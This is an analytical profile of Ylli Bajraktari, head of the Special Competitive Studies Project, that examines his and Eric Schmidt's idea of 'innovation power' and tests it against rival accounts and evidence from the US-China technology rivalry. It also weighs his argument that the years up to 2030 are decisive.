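# Ylli Bajraktari on innovation power and the technology rivalry between the United States and China

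## Bajraktari's career and the origin of the term

Ylli Bajraktari is an American national security specialist who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit think tank in Arlington, Virginia. SCSP publishes proposals on how the United States should handle artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, mostly with China in mind. Bajraktari's main argument is that a country's strength now depends on its *innovation power*, meaning its ability to invent, adopt, and adapt or integrate new technologies quickly. He took the term from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chairs SCSP and whose family foundation funds it. They have worked together since the late 2010s and co-wrote one of the texts behind the argument, so it is easy to credit one of them with what the other wrote.

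### From the Pentagon to the AI commission

Bajraktari comes from Kosovo, and he traces his view of American power to the war there. In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, an SCSP-sponsored interview in *Foreign Affairs*, he recalled watching the US military lead NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbian forces. He called it his "first encounter with U.S. power used for good", and said he went into government service to return the favor. This experience is relevant to his later argument, which assumes that other countries are better off when the United States leads.

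Bajraktari joined the Defense Department in 2010. According to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Meet the SCSP team*, he began in the policy office as country director for Afghanistan and later for India. He then became special assistant to General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and held several posts under Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, whom he calls his closest mentor. He left the Pentagon for the White House to become chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

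The 2017 National Security Strategy came out during McMaster's time in office. On the Washington AI Network podcast (2024), Bajraktari said it marked the point when Washington stopped encouraging China's growth and began to treat China as its main competitor. But he thought such government documents lacked a "technology piece", because innovation had moved from government to private companies since the end of the Cold War. After leaving the White House, he was a visiting research fellow at the National Defense University, where, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Yll Bajraktari*, he organised the first AI seminar for rising military and civilian leaders.

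Bajraktari became well known in his next post, as executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress had created the NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the yearly laws that set policy for the military. The temporary federal body had 15 members and was to recommend how the United States should develop and use AI for national security. Schmidt chaired it, Work was vice chair, and Bajraktari ran the staff until the commission closed on 1 October 2021.

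Bajraktari told the Washington AI Network that the commission existed for two reasons. Members of Congress were hearing from Silicon Valley that a powerful technology was coming, and they could see that China had announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and was picking companies as national champions. He said that because the mandate came from the armed services side of Congress, it was limited to national security and left out the economy, education and society.

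Some of the commissioners worked for companies that stood to gain if federal agencies bought more AI, which the commission went on to urge. They included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz of Oracle; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the commission in 2019 over its secrecy, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission must hold open meetings and give the public its records.

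The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021, warning that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. The commissioners wanted federal spending on non-defense AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. They also proposed a new academy to train technical staff for government, and green cards for anyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university. In his letter in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, Bajraktari thanked the agencies that had lent the commission military and civilian personnel. He later told AI Today (2025), a magazine tied to SCSP's annual exhibition, that the report was the country's first national security document centred on technology strategy.

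At a Council on Foreign Relations panel in mid-2024, *A Strategy for U.S. Competitiveness in Innovation*, Bajraktari said of the commission, "We were able to pass fifty-five pieces of legislation". A few months earlier, he had told the Washington AI Network that "we count more than 50". The count is therefore his own side's, and he did not list the laws on either occasion. He is probably counting individual provisions, many of them in the long annual defense acts, since the act for 2021 alone included most of the commission's first batch of recommendations. By one estimate, Congress and the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of the commission's recommendations by December 2024.

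He also includes the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which committed more than $50 billion to the American semiconductor industry, but this is the weakest part of the claim. The commission had argued for such spending for years, but Congress passed the act about ten months after the commission closed. When Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote about the act that year, they stressed that it came only after a two-year supply-chain crisis and a Pentagon warning about dependence on Asian suppliers. The commission did get a good number of its ideas into law, and it was early in pushing for chip funding, but the figure of fifty-five is harder to confirm.

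### The Special Competitive Studies Project

SCSP began as a way to keep the commission's people together. In the summer of 2021, Schmidt was finishing a book on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who spoke fondly of the Special Studies Project he had directed in the 1950s. Schmidt asked Bajraktari whether they should revive it. Bajraktari told the Washington AI Network that he had never heard of the project. He drafted a one-page plan and called Work, who liked it but insisted on putting "competition" in the title because a competition has a winner and a loser. This is why SCSP's name includes the word "competitive."

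The Rockefeller Brothers Fund funded the original project, which ran from 1956 to 1960. Nelson Rockefeller conceived it, and Kissinger organised panels of well-known people to write about defence, foreign policy, the economy and education. The panel on military strategy rushed out its report after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The report called for a large arms build-up to counter a perceived Soviet superiority, and President Eisenhower took up many of its recommendations in January 1958. The United States turned out to be ahead, at least in long-range missiles, which makes the project a slightly awkward precedent for an organisation that warns about a rival catching up.

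SCSP has copied the form closely, with six panels of its own on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms. Many of its senior staff and some of its board came straight from the commission. The board includes Work and Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee when Congress set up the NSCAI. According to AI Today, Thornberry made the call that brought Schmidt in.

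SCSP is funded by the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, part of the Schmidt family's group of foundations, according to Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a directory entry from May 2026 that still lists Bajraktari as president and chief executive. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had helped write AI laws in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. These interests don't make the argument about innovation power false, but because Schmidt chairs and funds Bajraktari's organisation, Bajraktari's agreement with him isn't independent support for it.

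Accounts differ on who founded SCSP. In the launch announcement by the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021), dated 5 October 2021, Schmidt said "I am starting the SCSP" and introduced Bajraktari as the person who would run it. A publisher's biography, HBG Academic's *Eric Schmidt*, names only Schmidt as founder. Bajraktari told the Senate two years after the launch that he and Schmidt had co-founded it, and the sponsored interview has the same version. The disagreement is mostly about the word "founder", since Schmidt decided to start SCSP and funded it, while Bajraktari wrote the plan and built the staff.

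### The texts, and who coined the term

The two men first set out their case together in *America Could Lose the Tech Contest with China*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. The article came out in late summer 2022, after the CHIPS and Science Act and before 16 September, when OODA Loop's *A Proactive National Technology Strategy in the Great Power Competition with China* (2022) discussed it as a recent piece. WITA, a Washington trade association, republished its opening.

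Schmidt and Bajraktari complained that Washington reacts late. The chip money arrived only after shortages had hurt the economy and the Pentagon had found that it relied on East Asian suppliers for 98 percent of its commercial chips. American diplomats stepped up their campaign against Chinese equipment for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, in 2019. By then, the state-subsidised Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE had undercut their Western competitors and seemed settled in the networks of American allies. The NSCAI delivered its AI plan four years after China had adopted a national AI strategy. Schmidt and Bajraktari proposed a national plan to unite government, companies and universities before the next technologies arrive, including biotechnology and new ways of producing and storing energy.

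The examples are real, but they were chosen because Washington was late, so these three cases cannot show how often it is. They also do not show whether an earlier plan would have chosen the right technologies. They do establish the complaint that the later idea addresses, which is that Washington is slow, and if slowness is the problem, it makes sense to measure a country by its speed.

Schmidt named this idea "innovation power". *Innovation Power*, an essay he wrote alone for the March/April 2023 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, begins with Ukraine's use of technology against a much larger Russian army and moves to a general claim about geopolitics. Bajraktari told the Council on Foreign Relations that innovation power was "a term coined by Eric Schmidt our chair", and he credited "Eric" again in the sponsored interview.

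Bajraktari's own fullest early use of it is in a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and three other senators heard from outside experts. The statement has no date, but he mentions SCSP's September 2023 summit as having taken place the month before, which puts it in October 2023. Bajraktari, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, defined innovation power as "the ability to invent, adopt, and integrate new technologies", this time without mentioning where the term came from. (He used the spelling "Yll" in this period, and a search for "Ylli" alone will miss some of his work. Ylber Bajraktari, SCSP's vice president for policy, is a different person.)

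Most of the statement is a list of requests to Congress:

- **Funding.** $32 billion for non-defense AI research, starting with full funding for the science half of the CHIPS and Science Act.
- **Tools.** A National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students data and *compute*, meaning the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that is used to train and run AI models. Bajraktari hoped this would stop expertise from collecting in a handful of companies.
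- **People.** More H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, a national commission on automation and jobs, and guidelines for using AI in classrooms.
- **Organisation.** A Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House under the vice president, with a separate office to analyse technology trends around the world.
- **Governance.** Regulation by existing agencies, sector by sector, with their effort going to the uses of AI that matter most to society, for good or ill. A central authority might follow later.

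Bajraktari noted that the first two requests came from the NSCAI, so although the term was new in 2023, a good part of the programme under it dated from 2021. The definition gives invention and adoption equal weight, but the statement gives more space to invention. Most of the requests are for things that help a country invent, such as research money and computing power. Only a few, such as the one about classrooms, deal with getting people to use what already exists.

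His later statements are mostly spoken. The Washington AI Network recorded its podcast with him in March 2024. That May, SCSP published a long strategy report. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the report as a guide to mainstream thinking in Washington. Bajraktari presented the report at the Council on Foreign Relations about three weeks after it appeared, and again at Harvard in a talk for the Belfer Center's *Strategic Competition in the Age of AI*. By then he was using the term *techno-economic competition* for the whole contest with China over who builds, uses and sets the rules for key technologies.

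Part of the discussion at the Council was about *export controls*, government rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced chips from China. An investor in the audience asked about *open-weight models*, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The panel called these open source. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, asked Bajraktari whether he would worry most about a Chinese lead in quantum computing, a Chinese breakthrough in fusion energy, or a Chinese takeover of Taiwan and its chip industry. Bajraktari said all of them were worrying, but his biggest concern was China getting ahead in *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do any mental task that a human can. Thompson had not listed it.

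## What innovation power means and how it is supposed to work

Schmidt's 2023 essay defined innovation power with three verbs: invent, adopt and adapt. Bajraktari usually replaces "adapt" with "integrate", as he did for the Senate. In the sponsored interview *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, he added that a country must do all this "as fast as it can in all aspects of life".

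In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of Bajraktari's remarks from June 2024, the verbs are "create, adapt, and integrate", without "adopt". "Adapt" is probably a mishearing of "adopt", since the two words sound almost alike and the Council marks the transcript as uncorrected. Elsewhere in it, Bajraktari appears to say that China has "signal fusion", when he must have meant *civil-military fusion*, China's policy of having private companies and research serve military as well as commercial aims.

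The change from "adapt" to "integrate" slightly alters the meaning. Engineers adapt a technology by altering it for a new use, whereas an army or a hospital integrates it by changing its own training, budgets and habits. SCSP's staff wrote "adapt to" new technologies, which also means that the country has to change rather than the technology. This emphasis suits Bajraktari, a former Pentagon official, who closed the Council discussion with the Pentagon's trouble in buying and integrating software. None of these versions mentions scale, although a country can adopt a technology quickly in a few places and stay much the same everywhere else. At the Council, Bajraktari used the word "scale" only to describe how war is changing.

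### Foundation of power, or a separate kind

The two men differ more over how innovation power relates to other kinds of power. Schmidt treated it as now the foundation of military, economic and cultural power. New weapons strengthen an army, platforms and technical standards give a country economic leverage, and good research makes the country attractive to others.

Bajraktari usually treats innovation power as a separate kind of power. He told the Council that military power, economic power and soft power (the ability to attract others instead of coercing them) are "no longer sufficient" for leading the world. According to GovCIO Media's *Innovation, Emerging Tech Will Define Global Power Structure*, he told defence reporters that nations now compete every day on "this innovation power domain", as well as in the military and economic ones. In the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Vision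 for Competitiveness* (2024), his staff also called it "a new form of power" and listed America's innovation strength separately from its economic and military strength. He isn't fully consistent, though, because in the sponsored interview he said that innovation power increasingly defines a nation's power, which is closer to Schmidt's view.

If Schmidt is right, a country that falls behind in innovation will later lose military and economic strength, and research funding is a kind of defence spending. But nobody can then observe innovation power directly, only through its effects, such as better weapons, richer companies and greater appeal.

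On Bajraktari's reading, a country could stay strong in innovation while its army or diplomacy weakened, and use that strength to compensate. His staff hoped for something like this, writing that as rivals contest American military and diplomatic power, America's decisive advantage "may come from its innovation power". For that to work, innovation has to give a country influence directly rather than through weapons, trade or reputation. Bajraktari proposes rule-setting as the way it does this, since he thinks that whoever gets ahead in a technology decides the rules for it. But Schmidt had already counted standards as economic leverage, so even rule-setting is hard to separate from economic power, and Schmidt's reading is easier to defend.

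### The loop and the triangle

Schmidt described innovation as a loop in which someone invents a technology and companies, households or soldiers adopt it. Adoption brings in money and shows what works. Engineers then adapt the technology to what users want, and the profits, data and skills gained go into the next invention.

Speed matters because the gains compound. Suppose two countries each improve a technology by 20% per round, but a round takes one country 12 months and the other 18. After six years, the faster country has finished six rounds, and its technology is about three times as good as at the start. The slower country has finished four, and its technology is about twice as good, although neither country is better at inventing.

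Schmidt singled out AI because it can speed up the loop itself. A better battery improves cars, but a better AI model can also help researchers find the next battery or build the next model. The Special Competitive Studies Project's staff cited early examples of engineers using generative AI to design AI chips, and of scientists using it to look for battery materials and stabilise fusion reactors.

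This can go wrong in two ways. First, the slower country may copy the faster one, and Schmidt accepted that published research and open-source software now help rivals catch up quickly. The compounding produces a lasting lead only if the leader keeps most of what it learns to itself. Second, the loop stops if one link breaks. Kennedy (2026), in *The Power of Innovation*, gave the example of ball-point pens. In 2015 China's premier, Li Keqiang, complained that the country still depended on Switzerland and Japan for the tips. The government gave producers more than $20 million, and two years later a state-owned steel company announced that it had mastered the process. But China's imports of pen tips were still growing in 2023, because most Chinese firms in the supply chain had not switched.

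Bajraktari wants to keep the links together by rebuilding what he calls the "innovation triangle" of government, private companies and universities. The idea goes back to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research. His 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* argued that government should keep paying for science in peacetime. As Bajraktari tells it, most innovation during the Cold War happened in government labs. Washington then invested less in them, and private companies took the lead. Universities now need computing power that mostly belongs to those companies. In China, by contrast, he sees hardly any barrier between the private sector and the state.

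His history is too simple. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American research and development in the mid-1960s, but companies and universities did much of the work, and the transistor came from Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T. Bajraktari's staff gave a more careful account, in which the triangle has given way to a "new geometry" that also includes private investors and the people who build open-source software. Government still funds most basic research, but it has lost much of its ability to steer what comes afterwards.

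According to the staff, the main gap lies between invention and adoption. Public money supports early research and venture capital supports young companies, but neither suits a technology that needs large sums for many years before it sells. The staff therefore proposed raising federal research spending from 0.73 percent of GDP in 2022 to 1 percent by 2030, setting up a joint public and private fund, and making the government the first buyer of unproven products. They also wanted national programmes modelled on the Apollo moon landings, each under one accountable manager. This account of the loop is more practical than the definitions because it identifies which link breaks most often and who might repair it.

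### Ukraine, 4G and the electric car

Ukraine suited Schmidt's argument because Russia was stronger by the usual measures. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it had more than twice as many soldiers as Ukraine and a military budget more than ten times as large. Ukraine moved its government data to the cloud, adapted a mobile app for public services so that citizens could report Russian units, and stayed online through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX.

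The example supports only part of the concept. Ukraine quickly adopted and cleverly adapted satellites and cloud computing that it had not invented, so a country can apparently have considerable innovation power while others do most of the inventing. Schmidt granted that Ukrainian resolve, Russian weakness and Western aid also mattered, and the case offers no way to separate their effects from those of technology. Rivals can also learn by watching. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, traced how Chinese analysts pick out innovations from the drone war and how China's military turns them into training, procurement and hardware.

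With 4G, the generation of mobile networks that spread in the 2010s, the loop worked much as Schmidt described. The early rollout of fast networks across the United States enabled apps such as Uber, which needed good mobile data. Uber improved its product at home, took it abroad, and learned more from its new customers. But the first public 4G service opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, and European companies supplied much of the equipment. The American advantage came from covering a large market early and building apps on the network.

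Being first was not enough to keep the United States ahead in electric cars. General Motors brought out the EV1 in 1996, leased roughly a thousand, and later took them back and crushed most of them. Tesla reached the mass market two decades later. China now leads in both the cars and the batteries. Kennedy describes BYD, a Chinese company, as the world's largest maker of electric vehicles, with a lithium iron phosphate battery that gives its cars a range of 500 to 600 kilometres. Researchers at the University of Texas had identified that material as a promising battery electrode in the 1990s.

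The Special Competitive Studies Project's staff drew a similar conclusion. They counted electric vehicle batteries, 5G, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones as American losses, and wrote that most of these were "not due to a lack of imagination or invention" but to a lack of resources, organisation and early policy. If they are right, a programme that mainly funds invention would not have prevented most of the losses that motivate it.

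### Whether it predicts anything

The outcomes of these cases were known before anyone applied the term, which is a serious weakness. An analyst can say that Ukraine held out because it had innovation power, and then cite its survival as evidence of that power. The answer also depends on what one measures and when. For electric cars, an analyst would have picked the United States by measuring invention in 1996, but China by measuring adoption in the 2010s. Schmidt expected innovation power to decide the rivalry between the two countries. To test this claim, he would have to say beforehand how to measure innovation power, how much each part counts, and how long the effects take to appear.

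People were looking for such a measure well before Schmidt coined the term. Writing for RAND, an American research institute, Tellis (2000) pointed out that some indexes had ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, although the Soviet Union collapsed and Iraq proved ineffectual in war. He wanted analysts to look beyond visible military assets to things such as a country's aptitude for innovation.

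The best-known measure today is the Global Innovation Index, which combines 78 indicators in seven groups. China ranks tenth among 139 countries, according to Kennedy in *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*. It is ahead of the United States in infrastructure and in knowledge and technology outputs, and well behind in institutions and market sophistication. But China's research and development spending, adjusted for prices, rose from about $33 billion in 2000 to $1.03 trillion in 2024, slightly more than the American total of $1.01 trillion.

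Neither number measures innovation power. Singapore ranks above China in the index but is not the stronger country, so any measure of power has to account for size. Spending is an input and doesn't show whether anyone uses the results. A measure closer to the definition would record how long a country takes to get from a first working product to wide use, how many firms or military units have the product, and how often they improve it.

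### Jeffrey Ding and the case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers the strongest rival account in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He starts from *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity or computers, which many industries can use. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), written for the International Monetary Fund, summarises Ding's claim that countries rise by spreading such technologies across many sectors rather than by dominating a few leading industries. This spread, called *diffusion*, depends heavily on having enough ordinary engineers and technicians who can put a technology to work.

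Ding used historical case studies and statistical analysis. Japan in the 1980s is his most useful case here, because it seems to have done what innovation power requires. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, Japan led in semiconductors, consumer electronics and computer hardware, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to Americans bringing computers into far more workplaces and having a wider base of software engineers. Japan also had a burst property bubble and about half the American population, so the case does not prove his explanation. But it shows that a country can lead in the fashionable industries for a decade without becoming the leading power.

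Bajraktari already accepts much of this argument by including "adopt" and "integrate" in his definition. The Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* describes Ding's subject as why some states were better at "adapting and embracing new technologies at scale", which is close to one of Bajraktari's own definitions. When Bajraktari says that a country must integrate technology into its economy and society, he is talking about diffusion. Going by the definition alone, Ding's disagreement with him is about how much weight to give each verb.

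Bajraktari and Ding disagree about how much it matters to be first. Bajraktari described the contest over AGI as a question of "who gets there first". On Ding's account, the first country to build a general-purpose technology gains little if another country puts it to better use over the following decades. The two views imply different government spending. National programmes on the Apollo model help a country reach a technological frontier, while diffusion calls for technical colleges and help for ordinary firms, which get much less space in Bajraktari's requests to Congress. Ding's account also gives Americans less reason to worry, because he argued in The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies.

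Ding's theory is mainly about economic growth, but the outcome of a war can depend on narrower advances. An army may benefit from a new missile or from breaking an enemy code within months, long before any effect on national productivity. If AI speeds up research as much as Schmidt expects, an early lead in AI could also be worth more than an early lead in electricity was. His case for being first depends on that speedup and on rivals being slow to copy the results.

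### How far China's gains have turned into power

Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has studied the step that Schmidt and Bajraktari mostly assume. His March 2026 study draws on eight years of work, including anonymous interviews with executives, engineers and officials in China and elsewhere, and on statistics and Chinese documents. He first asked where China had succeeded technically, and then whether that success had given it more military strength and influence over international technical standards.

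He sorted industries by whether China succeeded and whether it disrupted the world market along the way:

| | Little disruption | Much disruption |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | Pharmaceuticals | Electric vehicles |
| **Failure** | Commercial aircraft | Advanced semiconductors |

China's innovative strength varies widely by industry. It now originates about 30 percent of the world's new innovative drugs, largely thanks to scientists who trained and worked in the West before returning. Its state-owned aircraft maker planned to deliver 75 of its new C919 airliners in 2025 but delivered only 15, and nearly every critical system in the plane comes from abroad. Kennedy expects this unevenness to last, which makes it hard to assign China a single level of innovation power. He also found that political freedom may help innovation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, whereas SCSP's staff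 had presented freedom to think and experiment as the source of America's advantage.

Kennedy's findings suggest that civil-military fusion has helped the Chinese military less than Bajraktari's remarks imply. He judged that the policy had probably not improved Chinese weapons systems much, although commercial firms had likely made substantial contributions in AI, satellites, reusable rockets and drones. Between 2012 and 2020, Chinese authorities set up more than 80 special funds for civil-military fusion, worth $108.5 billion in total, but Huawei alone spent almost twice as much on research in those years. Commercial companies and the military also distrust each other, so there are barriers between them. Hard evidence about the Chinese military is scarce, and Kennedy worded these findings as likelihoods.

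Technical standards are a better test of Bajraktari's claim that leaders set the rules. Kennedy found a direct link between Chinese companies' growing capability and their influence over standards. This is most visible in mobile networks, where Chinese experts now chair more working groups in the main standards body than experts from any other country. Yet China has not been able to dominate the outcome in any sector. The standards bodies have rules and many other members. Kennedy thinks the most serious threats to the system came when Washington tried to shut Chinese firms out and pushed them towards standards of their own.

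Kennedy's definition of technological leadership includes scale, which is missing from all the versions of innovation power. He includes cutting-edge work, a healthy research system, the capacity to produce in huge quantities, and good channels for getting products to users. He warns that these need different policies, which sometimes work against each other. Money and engineers devoted to reaching a frontier first are not available to spread existing technology, and a definition that only lists abilities does not help a government choose between them.

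## Why he says the years to 2030 are decisive

In June 2024, Bajraktari told the Council on Foreign Relations that 2025 to 2030 is "the most critical period in this decade if not in this century". He was presenting his staff's new report, *Vision for Competitiveness: Mid-Decade Opportunities for Strategic Victory*. In autumn 2026, SCSP still gave its aim as winning the techno-economic competition "between now and 2030".

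### A report modelled on NSC-68

Bajraktari's staff took NSC-68 as their model. A committee led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, wrote that secret paper for President Truman in early 1950. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and communists had taken power in China. The committee called for a large military build-up and a worldwide effort to contain communism. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later wrote that the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into a decision. The Special Competitive Studies Project quotes this line in its introduction.

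NSC-68 unnerved Truman, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, it looked likely to be forgotten. Then the Korean War began, ten weeks after the paper first circulated, and American defence spending roughly tripled.

In *NSC 68*, Nitze's committee weighed four courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of the free world's political, economic and military strength. SCSP's staff kept the first two, dropped war, and recommended mobilising the free world's "technological, economic, and military strength". The two alternatives are easy to reject, since the staff consider the first inadequate and the second is a full retreat from the world. The staff did not weigh competing with China while negotiating limits on the most dangerous uses of AI. Nitze's committee had at least begun its options with a section on the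 role of negotiation.

NSC-68 also set a deadline. It estimated that by mid-1954 the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs for a devastating surprise attack, and 1954 became known as the year of maximum danger. When no attack came that year, Nitze's admirers could credit the build-up, while his critics could say he had exaggerated the threat. Bajraktari's deadline will be hard to judge for the same reason. If the United States is still ahead in 2030, he can credit the policies that SCSP urged.

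The 2024 report has three pillars. The first is the innovation system, made up of government, companies, universities and newer members. The second is the use of the resulting technology in diplomacy, intelligence and war to counter China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the staff call the "Axis of Disruptors." The third is the economy, including factories, trade with allies and a workforce that can use AI.

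Bajraktari told the Council that the United States must lead in six technologies: AI, chips, advanced networks such as 5G and 6G, energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. SCSP's press release, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases A Vision for Competitiveness*, lists "Artificial General Intelligence" where he said AI. The difference matters for the deadline because a race to build one decisive system could plausibly end by 2030, while the spread of AI through an economy has no obvious end.

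### The argument in premises

Bajraktari has not set out the case for the deadline step by step. Put together from the Council panel and the sponsored interview, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds and uses a technology sets its standards and rules for everyone else.
2. Leads reinforce themselves, so the country that is ahead when the rules take shape tends to stay ahead.
3. China has announced dates by which it means to lead, and it is spending heavily to meet them.
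4. The United States is ahead in most of these technologies, but it can lose that lead.
5. The competition up to 2030 will therefore decide who sets the rules for the rest of the century.

In *Ylli Bajraktari Has a New Vision for U.S. Competitiveness*, he said that this decade "will set the foundations for the rest of this century". That follows only if early leads last, a second premise that he leaves unstated.

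For the third, he cited China's Made in China 2025 plan, its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Xi Jinping's aim of leading in science and technology by 2035. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, said the 2030 goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on China's AI plans. An announced date is evidence of intent, but China's record of meeting such targets is mixed. Made in China 2025 went well in electric cars and badly in the most advanced chips.

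China's goals for 2030 are also unclear. At a January 2026 panel on the government's AI Plus plan, summarised in Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026), Professor Gong Ke said that the plan puts spreading and adopting AI ahead of developing AGI. The plan aims for AI agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. That would be a different contest from the race to AGI that Bajraktari describes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar point, attributing the difference to limits on Chinese industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. This doesn't rule out a Chinese push for AGI. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, openly states that AGI is its goal.

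Bajraktari has other reasons for choosing these years. In the sponsored interview, he said he expected the "first sparks" of AGI's impact during the next presidential term, and at the Council he mentioned China's ambitions towards Taiwan. His staff added that a slowing economy and a shrinking population could make China more aggressive abroad. But those weaknesses could also mean that America's position will improve with time and the years after 2030 will be easier.

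### Huawei and 5G

His main example is 5G. Bajraktari told the Council that most of the world map of Huawei's 5G business "looked red" until Washington began to slow the company down, except for the United States, Britain and Australia. Britain is a poor exception, because its operators had installed Huawei's 5G equipment and the government told them in July 2020 to remove it by the end of 2027. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, asked how confident he was that Huawei had built back doors into these networks. Bajraktari said the company was "probably doing it right now" and agreed when Thompson suggested 100 percent, but he gave no evidence.

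The case fits the first premise only in part, because Huawei's success brought Chinese engineers more influence over mobile standards but, as Kennedy found, not control of them. It fits the second premise better, because a phone company that has put up thousands of antennas will be reluctant to replace them. Yet the British decision shows that a government can reverse even such a lead if it is willing to pay.

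Bajraktari's argument needs a stronger claim about 5G than SCSP's staff made. They wrote that China had won the race to deploy it commercially around the world, but that the contest over the next generation of networks "has yet to be decided". If the United States can still win 6G, losing 5G did not settle much. The loss also did not carry over into other fields, since American companies went on to lead in generative AI even though China had also taken the lead in solar panels and commercial drones.

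### Whether leads last

The second and fourth premises are in tension. If leads reinforce themselves, the American lead in AI should be growing, and there is less reason for alarm. If leads fade, a Chinese lead in 2030 would fade too, and would not decide the rest of the century. Schmidt's own remark about how quickly rivals can now catch up suggests that leads fade. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier innovation. Those who accept this criticism should also doubt that China could lock in a lead.

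Bajraktari could keep both premises if American leads were temporary and Chinese leads were lasting. He has come close to saying so. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that at a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026 he described a "Chinese playbook" in which China steals, copies or otherwise acquires a technology, builds it at home, scales it up, and then sells it cheaply around the world. He cited 5G, drones and solar panels. On this account, the inventor loses its lead once others have copied the product, while the low-cost producer keeps its lead because competitors go out of business.

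The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) makes a version of this argument for AI. Freely available Chinese models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, and the commission regards China's open models and manufacturing strength as "mutually reinforcing". This supports the second premise better than 5G alone does, but it favors a policy of production and adoption more than a race to be first at the frontier.

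AGI could be another reason for the deadline. If a system could do the work of researchers, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close, so the date it arrived would matter enormously. Leads would fade before AI reached that threshold and compound afterward. The deadline would then depend on the threshold existing, on somebody reaching it by about 2030, and on the leader keeping its methods secret. Bajraktari has not argued for any of these in detail. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) rejects the idea of a single finish line and a single victor, on the grounds that the two countries are taking different paths to AI leadership.

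### What he has said about China's AI

In 2024 Thompson asked Bajraktari why he was so worried when American companies had the best language models, Nvidia's chips, and close ties to the Taiwanese and Dutch firms that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them. Bajraktari replied that AI was on a list of technologies China had set out to dominate, and that China had already got ahead in some of the others, including solar power and 5G, because "we closed our eyes". This is a fair reason not to rely on a lead, although he left out the technologies in which China had made less progress.

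He said on the same occasion that the United States still led "heavily" in most areas, but that his greatest worry was a Chinese lead in AGI. He had just read an article attributing much of China's AI progress to open-source models. When Thompson asked whether he would therefore support shutting such models down, he called that "probably a bridge too far" and said the task was to reduce the risk.

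By January 2025 he sounded more worried. *Ylli Bajraktari*, a page on the news aggregator Improve the News, quotes him as saying on 22 January that the United States had clear advantages but "China is rapidly catching up". The page does not link the quotation to an interview or article, so its context is uncertain. He may have been responding to R1, a reasoning model that rivalled some of the best American ones, which DeepSeek had released two days earlier.

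At Harvard in October 2026, he agreed that the United States remained ahead on frontier models but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". In 2024 he had explained China's strength by saying that its developers benefited from open models, but at Harvard he pointed to China's release of its own open models around the world, which he described as part of a long-standing strategy.

### The gap in late 2026

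These remarks are right about the trend, but "neck and neck" overstates how close the two countries are at the frontier, where the strongest models are still American. Speaking alongside Bajraktari at Harvard, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months and attributed it largely to better access to chips.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. According to ALGERIATECH's *China AI* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found in April that China trailed by only 2.7 percent in model performance. In August, BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, also described China as catching up despite a shortage of computing power. These findings are compatible with Sullivan's estimate, because scores bunch together when several models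 do well on the same test, so six months of progress can amount to a few percentage points.

Six months could matter a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development. But for a company that wants a cheap assistant for its customers, a model that is six months old may be good enough.

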